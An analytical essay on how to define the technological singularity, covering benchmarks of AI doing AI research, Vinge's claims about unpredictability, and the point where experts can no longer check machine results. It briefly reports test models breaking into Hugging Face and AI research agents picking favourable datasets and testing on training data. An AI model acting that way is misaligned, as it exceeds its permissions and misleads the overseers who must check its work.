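The proportionality thesis is about design ability, so the most relevant evidence comes from tests of AI on AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of that research, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight open-ended tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. In an example task that was not used in the test, the researcher has to pick the best 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

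As the Researcher, the model under test described experiments in words and read the reports. A second model, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the programs as the Coder. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The 24 recruited experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked with the same Coder and the same budget, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

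The main measure is a *compute multiplier*. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

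This comes close to the measure Thorstad asked for, because it grows exponentially and directly concerns AI design. But final scores from the same runs have grown more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no significant acceleration, and Opus 5.5's improvement over a naive starting point was only 14% larger than the best expert's. Models' efficiency at reaching an expert's result is improving faster than their ability to exceed it, which is roughly what diminishing returns would look like.

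The fixed Coder makes the comparison fair, but it also means Opus 5.5 never had to turn its own ideas into working code, so its score doesn't show how well it would do alone. The design also doesn't show what happens when experiment design and coding improve together, as they would in a real self-improvement loop. The experts had to work through the Coder too, so nobody measured how they would have done writing their own programs. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether separating the two jobs held models back, but only with Opus 4.8. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when they were separated, which is no detectable difference.

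Other gaps are unrelated to the Coder. The tasks ran on a single chip, whereas leading laboratories run many experiments at once on huge clusters. The tasks also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

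None of the 540 final submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result does not prove that AI cannot invent. The tasks probably reward good combinations of known methods over new ones, which makes them a poor test of how well AI or the experts would do when known methods are no longer enough.

TasteVal gives the Researcher its problem, so it also doesn't test the ability to decide what is worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Across 92 pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Still, the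 result suggests that in 2026 AI was better at carrying out a research programme than at choosing one.

### Whether there is one ladder to climb

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people were now in the singularity. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). One of their objections is that it makes no sense to say machines "surpass" humans, because intelligence is not a single scale on which both can be ranked. People learn continually by acting in the world, with bodies and needs, while a model learns from more text than anyone could read. Models far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer.

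That is a good objection to any definition that relies on one overall score. It doesn't affect Good's, because his ultraintelligent machine beats everyone at every intellectual activity, and we don't need a common scale to establish that. Similarly, an athlete who wins every event in a decathlon is the best under any points system, which matters only when athletes win different events. Present models beat people at some activities and lose to them at others, so by Good's definition they have not surpassed people, and Riemer and Peter are right about that.

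The self-improvement argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either. Chalmers anticipated the objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". It requires some capacity G, such as programming ability, for which a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. Enough G must also bring more of some other capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then G explodes and H rises with it, unless something prevents this.

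The objection still casts doubt on the link between G and H. Machines might become extraordinarily good at improving machine learning without becoming much better at diplomacy or medicine. Chalmers accepted that the strength of such links is an open question, but thought a machine poor at some task might still be good at designing another machine to do it.

### Whether a model that cannot change itself can take part

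Riemer and Peter's other objection is that a deployed model cannot improve itself. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in left the models' weights unchanged. To get a more capable model, a company needs another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy.

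This describes those systems accurately, and it would be decisive if the singularity required a single machine to rewrite itself, as Walsh's wording suggests. Good and Chalmers required only that one machine design the next. A frozen model can do that, just as an engineer can design a better computer without changing her own brain. But each generation needs a new training run, which limits how fast the generations can follow one another.

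Riemer and Peter concede that models already help to generate training data and write the code around other models, but stress that people still start and direct the process. The objection therefore depends on how much human help is too much. Jaffe and Sherburn discuss an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues that can put rough numbers on this. In it, AI progress sustains itself if each added point on an index of AI capability raises effective research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9%, leaving out any improvement in the choice of experiments. The 17% threshold is a numerical version of the proportionality thesis, which fails on their estimate.

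Jaffe and Sherburn then added their own result, assuming that it carries over from single-chip tasks to leading laboratories and that AI directs every experiment with no spending on human researchers. Under those assumptions, progress becomes self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. In this model, AI that does most of the research may still fall short of the self-improvement threshold, and whether an explosion occurs depends partly on the share of spending that still goes to people.

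## Definitions by the failure of prediction

In his 1993 essay, Vinge placed the singularity at the time when machines overtake human intelligence, and called it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The models are whatever people use to anticipate events. They would fail because greater minds would be driving those events, whether machines had overtaken people suddenly or over decades.

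The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces a passage in which Vinge recalled trying to write about a being of amplified intelligence. In his rejection letter, the editor John Campbell told him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge thought that science-fiction writers in general had met an "opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even interplanetary ones seemed to belong to a post-human age that might be close. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novelist has to supply a character's thoughts and conversation, while a forecaster may only need to know who will end up in charge.

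### Where the event-horizon comparison fails

In 1983, Vinge compared the technological singularity to "the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole", a phrase quoted by Transpolitica that describes the black hole's own singularity. Many writers explain his claim by comparing the technological singularity to the event horizon instead, which lies well outside that centre.

The difference matters because a horizon blocks observation, not prediction. Physicists cannot see into a black hole, but general relativity predicts what happens to a traveller who crosses the horizon, and if the black hole is large enough, she notices nothing special. The theory fails only at the singularity further in. In its account of Vinge's analogy, Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, in a version archived in 2014, accordingly places the breakdown of prediction at the singularity. Nobody receives signals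 from the future anyway, so a barrier that stopped only signals would not affect forecasting.

An event horizon is also perfectly sharp, and nothing that crosses it can return. The limits of forecasting need not have either property. (When company leaders spoke of an event horizon in 2025, they meant a point of no return, on the reading of the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*)

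In 1998 Vinge explained the comparison with relativity more modestly, as a way to convey a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. On that reading, forecasters would need better models but might be able to find them.

### Three claims about what people could not know

Vinge's statements over the years range across three claims of very different strength:

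- *Unpredictable details:* people cannot foresee exactly what a smarter agent will do.
- *Total unpredictability:* people cannot foresee anything about the world after the singularity. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".
- *Incomprehension:* people could not understand events even after they happened. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge called them "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

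Only the claim about details follows easily from the existence of a smarter agent. Incomprehension is a separate matter from prediction, because a flatworm in an opera house would learn nothing about opera by waiting for the performance. People, by contrast, often fail to predict a clever move and then understand it perfectly well once they see it. (Whether they can check that a result is correct is a further question.)

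Incomprehension also requires what Vinge called "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs from a human one in more than speed. He distinguished it from "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one but much faster. Such a mind might outpace everyone, but a person could have had the same thoughts, given enough time.

### What a weaker chess player can predict

Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for what people know about an agent smarter than they are. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so they had to give up predicting its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that as someone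 grows more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer of the game's outcome and less sure of the program's next move.

A thought experiment on Arbital shows how someone can be unable to predict a program's moves and still predict the result of the game. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and its human opponent, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, with the same probabilities she assigned. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

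If a chess player knows enough to think some moves likelier than others, the meaning of a surprising move also depends on her opponent. An unexpected move by Deep Blue suggests that it has seen something she missed, so her prospects are worse than she thought. An unexpected move by RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, is probably a blunder. She can therefore predict the result better than the moves, so unpredictable details do not imply total unpredictability.

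Chess is a favourable example, however, because it has fixed rules and three possible results, and people gave Deep Blue its goal. Knowing that a superintelligence will get what it wants doesn't help much unless we also know what it wants. Arbital replies that some inferences don't need the goal. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. That seems right, but such a guess falls far short of predicting what the machine would do to its surroundings. Also, a spectator can't predict the moves or the winner when two copies of Deep Blue play each other, and a world with several rival superintelligences might be similarly unpredictable.

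### The replies to Vinge in 1998

The fullest debate about Vinge's claim began when the economist Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list. Vinge remarked that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that machines could equal human minds. These critics mostly disputed his claim that what follows the singularity is unknowable.

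The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the world after the singularity were totally unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. He then predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he argued, some of their behaviour could be predicted by economic reasoning. He also expected the first superintelligence to have the values of the people who built it, probably, unless they made a serious mistake. The world would then settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each the best possible by some plausible set of values.

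Bostrom's point about action is strong, but his predictions are less secure. His prediction about values assumes that builders can give a machine the values they intend, which researchers still cannot do reliably. Bostrom also admitted that knowing a superintelligence's values might not be enough, since it could be hard to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them. Astronomers have seen no sign of the colonising wave he predicted, so either nobody close enough has built a superintelligence or the prediction is wrong. Vinge had suggested that other civilisations have become too strange for people to interact with, but in his 1998 replies he thought the silence would make more sense if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves.

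Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, asked what "unpredictable" means. A prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. A future is wholly unpredictable only if people have no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than another. But people can already rule out some outcomes. Relativity gives strong reasons to think that no machine will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology long before they can describe it.

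These exclusions refute the claim that nothing can be predicted, but they leave out most of what people want to know. Nielsen conceded that he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even now. Vinge accepted Nielsen's examples and mentioned an earlier prediction of his own about the world after the singularity. He had conjectured that any goal might be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success.

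Hanson disputed the claim that people could not understand superhuman minds. Vinge had compared people facing such minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, not because they are a certain number of levels less intelligent. People have language and general concepts, including a developed science of minds, so someone could explain a new kind of mind to them. A group can keep track of details that are too many for one person. Hanson expected the future to be harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as usual, but he saw no point at which prediction would suddenly become impossible.

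This is a good reply to the goldfish analogy, but it shows less than Hanson needed. Being able to follow every step of an explanation is little use if it would take five hundred years to read. Dividing the explanation among many readers helps only if someone can put the parts together.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, objected to the animal analogy by arguing that even an insect's simple model of the world can predict human behaviour in the respects that concern the insect. Insects do not understand people, but a butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and this is often correct. Lice and fleas have done well living with humans. However, an insect's model does not predict the use of insecticide, which limits how reassuring the argument is.

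Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, and everything beneath it would supply extraordinarily good intuition. He was prepared to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. Hanson complained on the list that this only meant superhuman minds would bring big changes. The complaint is fair if the aim is to define a threshold, because understanding can decline by degrees and Vinge did not say how much of a decline would count.

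### Runaway technology and failing models as separate events

Vinge's definition joins two events, a runaway in technology and a breakdown in people's models of the world. *Rationality Under AI Mediation*, an undated essay that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against text written with AI, argues that the second can happen without the first. It describes an "epistemic singularity" that is already happening, without any superintelligence, because people increasingly deal with the world through software. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may have no way to find out why, while the institutions that run such programs get better at predicting her behavior. The essay compares the result to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm shift, in which people can hardly express the new rules in the old terms.

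Whatever the merits of the source, it is true that people can lose track of how decisions are made while machines remain well below human level. Alexander Chislenko made a similar point in the 1998 discussion when he suggested that the world had already become unpredictable for most people. But the hiring example shows only that decisions have become opaque to the applicant. The employer may foresee them well, and applicants could seldom find out why a human manager had rejected them either. To call this a singularity, one would have to show that people predict their own lives less well than they used to, and the essay offers examples rather than measurements.

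Runaway progress could also occur without a failure of prediction. Bostrom asked in 1998 what people should say if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but prediction still worked. They could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but the answer affects what counts as evidence against a singularity. If unpredictability is part of the definition, a successful forecast made across the supposed threshold would show that no singularity had occurred. Otherwise, it would show only that Vinge was wrong about what a singularity is like.

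### Maxwell's singular points

An older use of the word links unpredictability to small causes. In an 1873 essay quoted by Transpolitica, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points", where an influence too small for any finite being to take into account can have results of the greatest importance. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight, and "the little spore which blights all the potatoes". He also describes a watershed, where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys a traveller descends into.

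Maxwell's singular points don't require a superior mind, and they limit prediction in a different way. The traveller can describe both valleys beforehand but doesn't know which one she will enter, whereas if Vinge's strongest claim is true, nobody can describe the valleys. This difference affects what people can do. At a singular point a small push may settle the outcome, so it is worth finding out which push would help. Vinge came close to this view when he wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people still have the freedom to set the initial conditions, though the right nudge may not be clear.

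Maxwell's sense fits the idea of a decisive turning point better than Vinge's does, because later differences result from what happens at a singular point. But it is too broad to define the singularity, since history is full of such points, which people usually recognise only afterwards.

This kind of instability would hamper machines too. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports an argument by Anderson and Lawrence that the complexity of the environment limits prediction, and therefore limits intelligence. If they are right, a superintelligence would succeed less reliably in the world than at chess, and people would find it harder to predict the outcome from its abilities alone.

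### Whose prediction, and how far ahead

Every past generation could predict only so far ahead. Nobody in 1800 could have given a useful description of 2000, and no singularity is needed to explain why. Anyone who defines the singularity by the failure of prediction therefore has to specify whose predictions fail and how far ahead.

In an interview with Blaschke, Vinge said that the later world is unknowable to "people on our side of the singularity", though it might not be to others. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Vinge (1998) agreed that for someone who became greater than human, "horizon" would be a better word, since a horizon recedes as one approaches it. He kept the stronger word, "singularity", because human minds had been flexible enough to adjust to what lay beyond earlier horizons, and he doubted that unaugmented minds could do so this time. He also doubted that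 someone who became greater than human would still be the same person, since a child is more than an enhanced embryo. Machines would have horizons too. If each generation of AI designs a smarter one, each will be unable to foresee its successor's exact choices, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its exact moves.

How far ahead people can predict depends on the question. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while forecasts of the weather on a particular day are of little use beyond about two weeks. For any class of questions, people could measure the *forecasting range*, the longest time ahead at which forecasters still do better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. With an ordinary horizon, the range stays about the same, so forecasters ten years later can see about ten years further into the future. Vinge's wall stands at a fixed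 event, so the range should shrink by a year each year, which people could in principle test.

In 2007 Reason magazine reported that many leading science-fiction writers were unwilling to speculate more than 20 years ahead. This might mean that people can no longer predict as far ahead, or just that literary fashion had changed. Even with good data on the range of prediction, someone would have to decide how short it must become to count as a singularity, and the range for politics might fall below that threshold decades before the range for energy use. The machines that make the world harder to predict could also help people predict it, and Vinge's phrase about people on our side does not specify whether those people may use the machines.

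## Definitions by the limit of expert checking

One definition places the singularity at the checking limit, the point past which no human expert can judge whether a machine's result is correct. Checking here means only establishing that the result is correct. Whether people may use machines matters even more under this definition.

The definition must also require the machine to be right, or at least right much more often than a person would be, because uncheckable statements are easy to produce. A one-line program could print "Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on the day he died", which no historian could ever check, but nobody would call that program a turning point in history. This added condition makes the threshold hard to observe, since establishing that the machine was right about a particular result would mean checking it.

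### Who has described the limit

The software engineer Steve Yegge named a personal form of this limit, the *discernment horizon*, in his June 2026 essay *The Flat Curve Society*. *Limits of Truth* (Pesce, 2026) quotes his definition, in which the horizon depends on "the hardest answer you can judge" rather than the hardest problem you can pose. The podcast notes in Dev Interrupted's *The discernment horizon, loop-driven development, and a wizard's very defensible pond* present the essay as a theory of what happens when leading models stop improving exponentially. A personal horizon could also make progress look flat when it isn't, because someone who can't tell a good answer from a better one will see no improvement.

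Mark Pesce, who writes on technology at the University of Sydney, extended the idea from one person to everyone. He argued that as machines improve, their outputs become too hard for the public to judge, then for the profession, then for professors, and finally for the handful of people who could referee the hardest papers in a field, after which no competent judge is left. He calls a system "relatively superintelligent" for an audience when its outputs routinely exceed that audience's capacity to judge them, so the same model could be relatively superintelligent for a patient but not for her doctor.

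Pesce assumes that expertise forms a single hierarchy, in which each level can judge everything the level below can. That is roughly true within pure mathematics, but a plumber may judge a proposed repair better than any professor of fluid dynamics.

Yaniv Romano, an engineer and computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, spoke of a "burden of verification" in a July 2026 interview with The Jerusalem Post. Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026) summarises his worry that models produce complex results within seconds, but people may need months or years to check them. Romano also thought the singularity might have arrived, by which he meant AI becoming better than people at solving problems. He treated checking as a separate difficulty that comes with it. One of his examples was a mathematical problem, solved by ChatGPT, that only someone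 with a high level of training could have solved. This shows that the model outperformed most people, but not that experts were unable to check its answer.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described a more general limit in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). He defined a verifier as an agent that can check a proof step by step, and pointed out that verifiers also make mistakes, so each verifier needs another to check it, without end. If each verifier independently misses a given error one time in ten, three will all miss it one time in a thousand and four will all miss it one time in ten thousand, but adding more never reduces the chance to zero.

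This limit on certainty applies to Euclid's proofs as much as to a machine's, so it can't by itself mark a turning point. Yampolskiy concluded that AI is unverifiable "and so potentially unsafe". The regress only weakly supports that conclusion, since people can't be certain that bridges are safe either, and he himself accepted that repeated checking can provide as much assurance as people are willing to pay for.

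Yegge and Pesce describe the checking limit under other names, Romano uses "singularity" for something else, and Yampolskiy's regress is not a threshold. Two other statements come closer to connecting the word to the limit. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) denied in November that a "post-human Singularity" had arrived, partly because human researchers still had to make sense of what the machines returned. The article also gave two reasons unrelated to understanding, that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In an interview with Popular Science, Yampolskiy said the whole point of the singularity is that progress becomes so quick that "you can't keep up". This is close to the volume version of the limit, described below, although failing to keep up with a field is not quite the same as failing to check its results.

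### What the definition leaves open

"No expert can check machine results" could mean some, most or all results. If it means some, and experts must check without tools, machines passed the limit long ago. In 2002 a team in Tokyo computed more than a trillion digits of pi, which would take a person over 30,000 years to read aloud at one digit a second. If it means all, machines may never pass the limit, because some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. If it means most, the answer depends on how one counts results, since a machine that produces a few uncheckable results can also produce a million simple sums.

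The definition must also specify whether the experts work alone. Suppose a proof runs to 10,000 pages and a careful reader can check ten pages a day. One expert would need about four working years. Fifty experts could divide the proof and finish in a month, but each would have to trust the others' checking of most of it. Yampolskiy lists the individual mathematician and the mathematical community as different kinds of verifier.

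Experts' ability to check results may also decline. Romano asked whom AI companies will hire to do this checking in one or two decades if today's students learn by letting AI think for them. By that reasoning, the world could reach the checking limit without any further improvement in machines, because experts would have become worse at checking.

Whether a system has passed the checking limit depends on how long experts have to check its work, as Pesce's account of a Go match shows. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and expert commentators thought its move 37 in the second game was probably a mistake. Go players now study it as one of the pivotal moves in the game's history. Pesce estimates that people took between hours and years to catch up, depending on who they were. AlphaGo had therefore passed the limit if the experts were allowed ten minutes rather than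 ten years.

The limit of expert checking depends most on whether the experts may use tools. Pesce observes that a proof checker, a program of a few thousand lines, works equally well however capable the proof's author was. Yampolskiy calls a mathematician with such a program a hybrid verifier. If the definition allows hybrid verifiers, formal mathematics may remain checkable indefinitely, provided that people can still read the statements of the theorems.

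The limit of expert checking also depends on what the experts can see. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two systems that carry out AI research and write it up. The systems made errors such as choosing favourable datasets and testing on training data. Reviewers could easily miss these errors in the finished papers, but could find them with the logs and the code. A company could therefore put a result beyond the experts' ability to check it by withholding its records.

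Finally, someone has to decide how sure an expert must be for work to count as checked. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. Mo notes that when psychologists repeated published studies in 2015, only 36% gave statistically significant results again. If checking means the ordinary review that papers received before AI, the standard is quite low, and a machine's work would have to be very obscure before experts could not check it. If checking means reaching near certainty, experts often failed to do this even with one another's work.

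### Producing, checking, understanding and judging worth

Suppose someone gives a machine a 600-digit number and it replies with two prime factors. No person could have *produced* the answer, but anyone with a laptop can *check* it in seconds by multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime. Perhaps nobody *understands* how the machine found them. Whether the answer was *worth wanting* is a separate question, because many encryption systems rely on such numbers being too hard to factor, and this one might protect a hospital's records.

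The checking limit concerns only people's ability to check whether a machine's answers are right, but much of what people write about it concerns understanding the answers or judging their worth. Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for example, defines a machine as incomprehensible if no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions it makes. People could still check all of such a machine's answers. A reader can also understand the strategy of a long proof without being able to say whether all the calculations are right.

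Pesce separates verification from discernment. Verification establishes that a result meets a stated demand. Discernment covers the surrounding questions, including whether the demand was worth stating, whether its premises hold, and whether the result means what the receiver thinks it means. He illustrates this with Croesus, the king of Lydia, who asked the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia. The oracle answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. Croesus had tested the oracle beforehand, and its answer was accurate, but he misread it.

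This distinction is useful, but it creates a problem for Pesce's argument. He adopts Yegge's definition, under which people reach the horizon when they can no longer check results. He then argues that verification survives any gap in ability and only discernment fails. But if people can verify a result with a proof checker, they can still check it, so by Yegge's definition they have not reached the horizon. Pesce describes a limit on understanding and judgment, which could arrive long before the limit on checking. He also overstates that limit when he says that discernment survives no gap at all. A patient whose pain has gone, for example, can tell that the treatment was worth having without knowing how it works.

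Pesce and Romano also seem to contradict each other about how hard checking is, because they compare different things. Pesce says checking is generally much easier than producing, however able the producer is. For a single agent, testing a proposed answer is often easier than finding one, as with the factors. Romano says producing takes seconds and checking takes years, but this compares a fast machine that produces with slow people who check. The people can easily take longer than the machine even though their task is smaller.

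### Too hard to check, or too many to check

In the *capacity version* of the checking limit, machines produce results that no expert can check, even with unlimited time. In the *volume version*, experts could check any single result, but machines produce results faster than experts can check them.

Suppose a field's experts can check 1,000 results a year, and machines start by producing 100 a year, a rate that doubles every six months. After t years, machines produce 100 × 2^(2t) results a year, which exceeds what the experts can check after about 20 months. Doubling the experts' speed would delay this by only six months.

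| Results experts can check in a year | Months until machines produce more |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 26 |
| 20,000 | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 80 |

Each doubling of the experts' speed lets them keep up for another six months, so making them 20 times faster gives them only about 26 more months. To keep up indefinitely, they would have to double their speed every six months too. Yet a single result in year ten is no harder to check than one in year one and takes an expert just as long, so by the capacity version no threshold has been crossed.

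In the volume version, experts can check only the results that matter most. They can also check a random sample. By checking 1,000 results, they could estimate the error rate among a billion to within about three percentage points. In the capacity version, sampling doesn't help, because experts can't check any of the results in the sample.

Biology has arguably passed the volume version already. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of experimentally determined structures, took about half a century to reach 200,000 entries. Mo asks which predictions will be tested experimentally when there are far more than laboratories can handle. The question matters because some predictions are wrong. A 2025 analysis she quotes found that AlphaFold 3 captured the overall shape of 74 receptor structures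 but often misplaced the small molecules that bind to them. Still, biologists can test almost any particular structure they care about, and few people would call AlphaFold's database a turning point in history just because nobody can test all of it.

The version of the definition based on volume doesn't require machines either. People did most of the research in AI, yet Yampolskiy told Popular Science that researchers publish so much, so fast, that an expert in the field no longer knows the state of the art.

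### What checking costs

Experts may also leave results unchecked because checking costs too much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models two costs. The cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost to verify the output falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and experience. The *measurability gap* is the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check, and it determines what share of AI work people can verify. Work falls into four kinds, depending on the two costs.

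| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and his co-authors think this explains why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, whose outputs users can judge in seconds. They worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a reason to use AI work that nobody has checked. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and $500 to check, and an unchecked report causes $800 of damage on average. Society would gain from the check, but if the firm bears only $200 of the damage and its customers bear the rest, the firm saves money by skipping it. Catalini and his co-authors call the harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, and they expect it to produce a "Hollow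 Economy", in which measured output soars but much of it is not what people wanted.

Catalini and his co-authors also argue that the supply of checkers will shrink. People become experts by doing routine work, so if AI takes over the junior jobs, fewer people will learn enough to check anything. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. Meanwhile, senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them, which they call the Codifier's Curse. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports that employment of younger workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%, a figure from research cited in the paper. That is consistent with a Missing Junior Loop, but it will take years to see whether it leaves fewer competent checkers.

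The model explains well why people might stop checking long before they become unable to. Its prediction that the gap will keep widening depends on checking staying expensive. Catalini and his co-authors consider using AI to check AI, but argue that systems with the same blind spots will approve each other's mistakes. That is a serious worry when one language model reviews another, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which works in a completely different way. They don't present any of this as a singularity. In their view, exactly when machines match people hardly matters, because human and machine intelligence are good at different things.

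At a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Mo tried to estimate how much the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it could grow. She started from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. At those rates, the length would double 8 to 15 times in five years. If human checking stays constant, she wrote, the gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 over that period.

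This estimate is too weak to rely on. Task length measures neither how many results agents produce nor how hard those results are to check. An agent that can work for a week instead of a day might deliver one larger program, which a set of tests can check in minutes. The arithmetic also works only if the gap is a ratio, but Mo defines it as a distance. If scientists produce 1,100 results and can check 1,000, the gap is 100, and doubling the output makes it 1,200, which is twelve times as large. The estimate also assumes that human checking stays constant, though much of her paper proposes ways to improve it. Her more modest claim, that output will grow faster than people's ability to review it, seems likely in at least some fields.

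### A conference that got twice as many papers

There are better numbers for theoretical computer science. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee wrote that AI tools had made it much easier to generate papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list that STOC posted in November 2026 had 1,665. The committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member, though they can call on outside reviewers.

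Submissions also rose at two other theory conferences, by 50% at SODA and by 66% at ITCS. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

STOC's response was a set of rules that it describes as experiments:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and every listed author must be human.
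- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. If nobody uploads one, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

The limit of five may do little to reduce the total if the growth comes from many new authors with one paper each. The video rule is more interesting because it tests understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for evidence that the authors understand their work, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A correct and important theorem could fail because its human authors can't explain it. That makes sense for a conference, where people come to hear talks and ask questions, but it means the rules are not mainly a defence against incorrect results.

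The submission numbers are evidence only for the volume version, and even there they need careful interpretation. The committee's stated concern was that it could not discuss so many papers properly, not that its members had met proofs they couldn't check. Reviewers are also getting faster. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observed that papers of near-conference quality produced almost entirely by AI were becoming more frequent, but that AI can also improve the speed and quality of reviewing. If submissions kept doubling every year, which a single year's jump can't establish, their growth would cancel out a 20-fold increase in reviewing speed in a little over four years.

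### Crossing one threshold without another

The checking limit, in its capacity version, is logically independent of the other definitions. Machines could cross the threshold set by any other definition while experts could still check every result, and experts could lose that ability while machines were still far from the threshold.

| Other threshold | Machines cross it, and experts can still check | Experts can't check, and machines haven't crossed it |
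|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | Automated factories double their output every month, making ordinary goods that buyers can test | In a stagnant economy, one machine designs a few medicines a year whose effects over a lifetime nobody can check |
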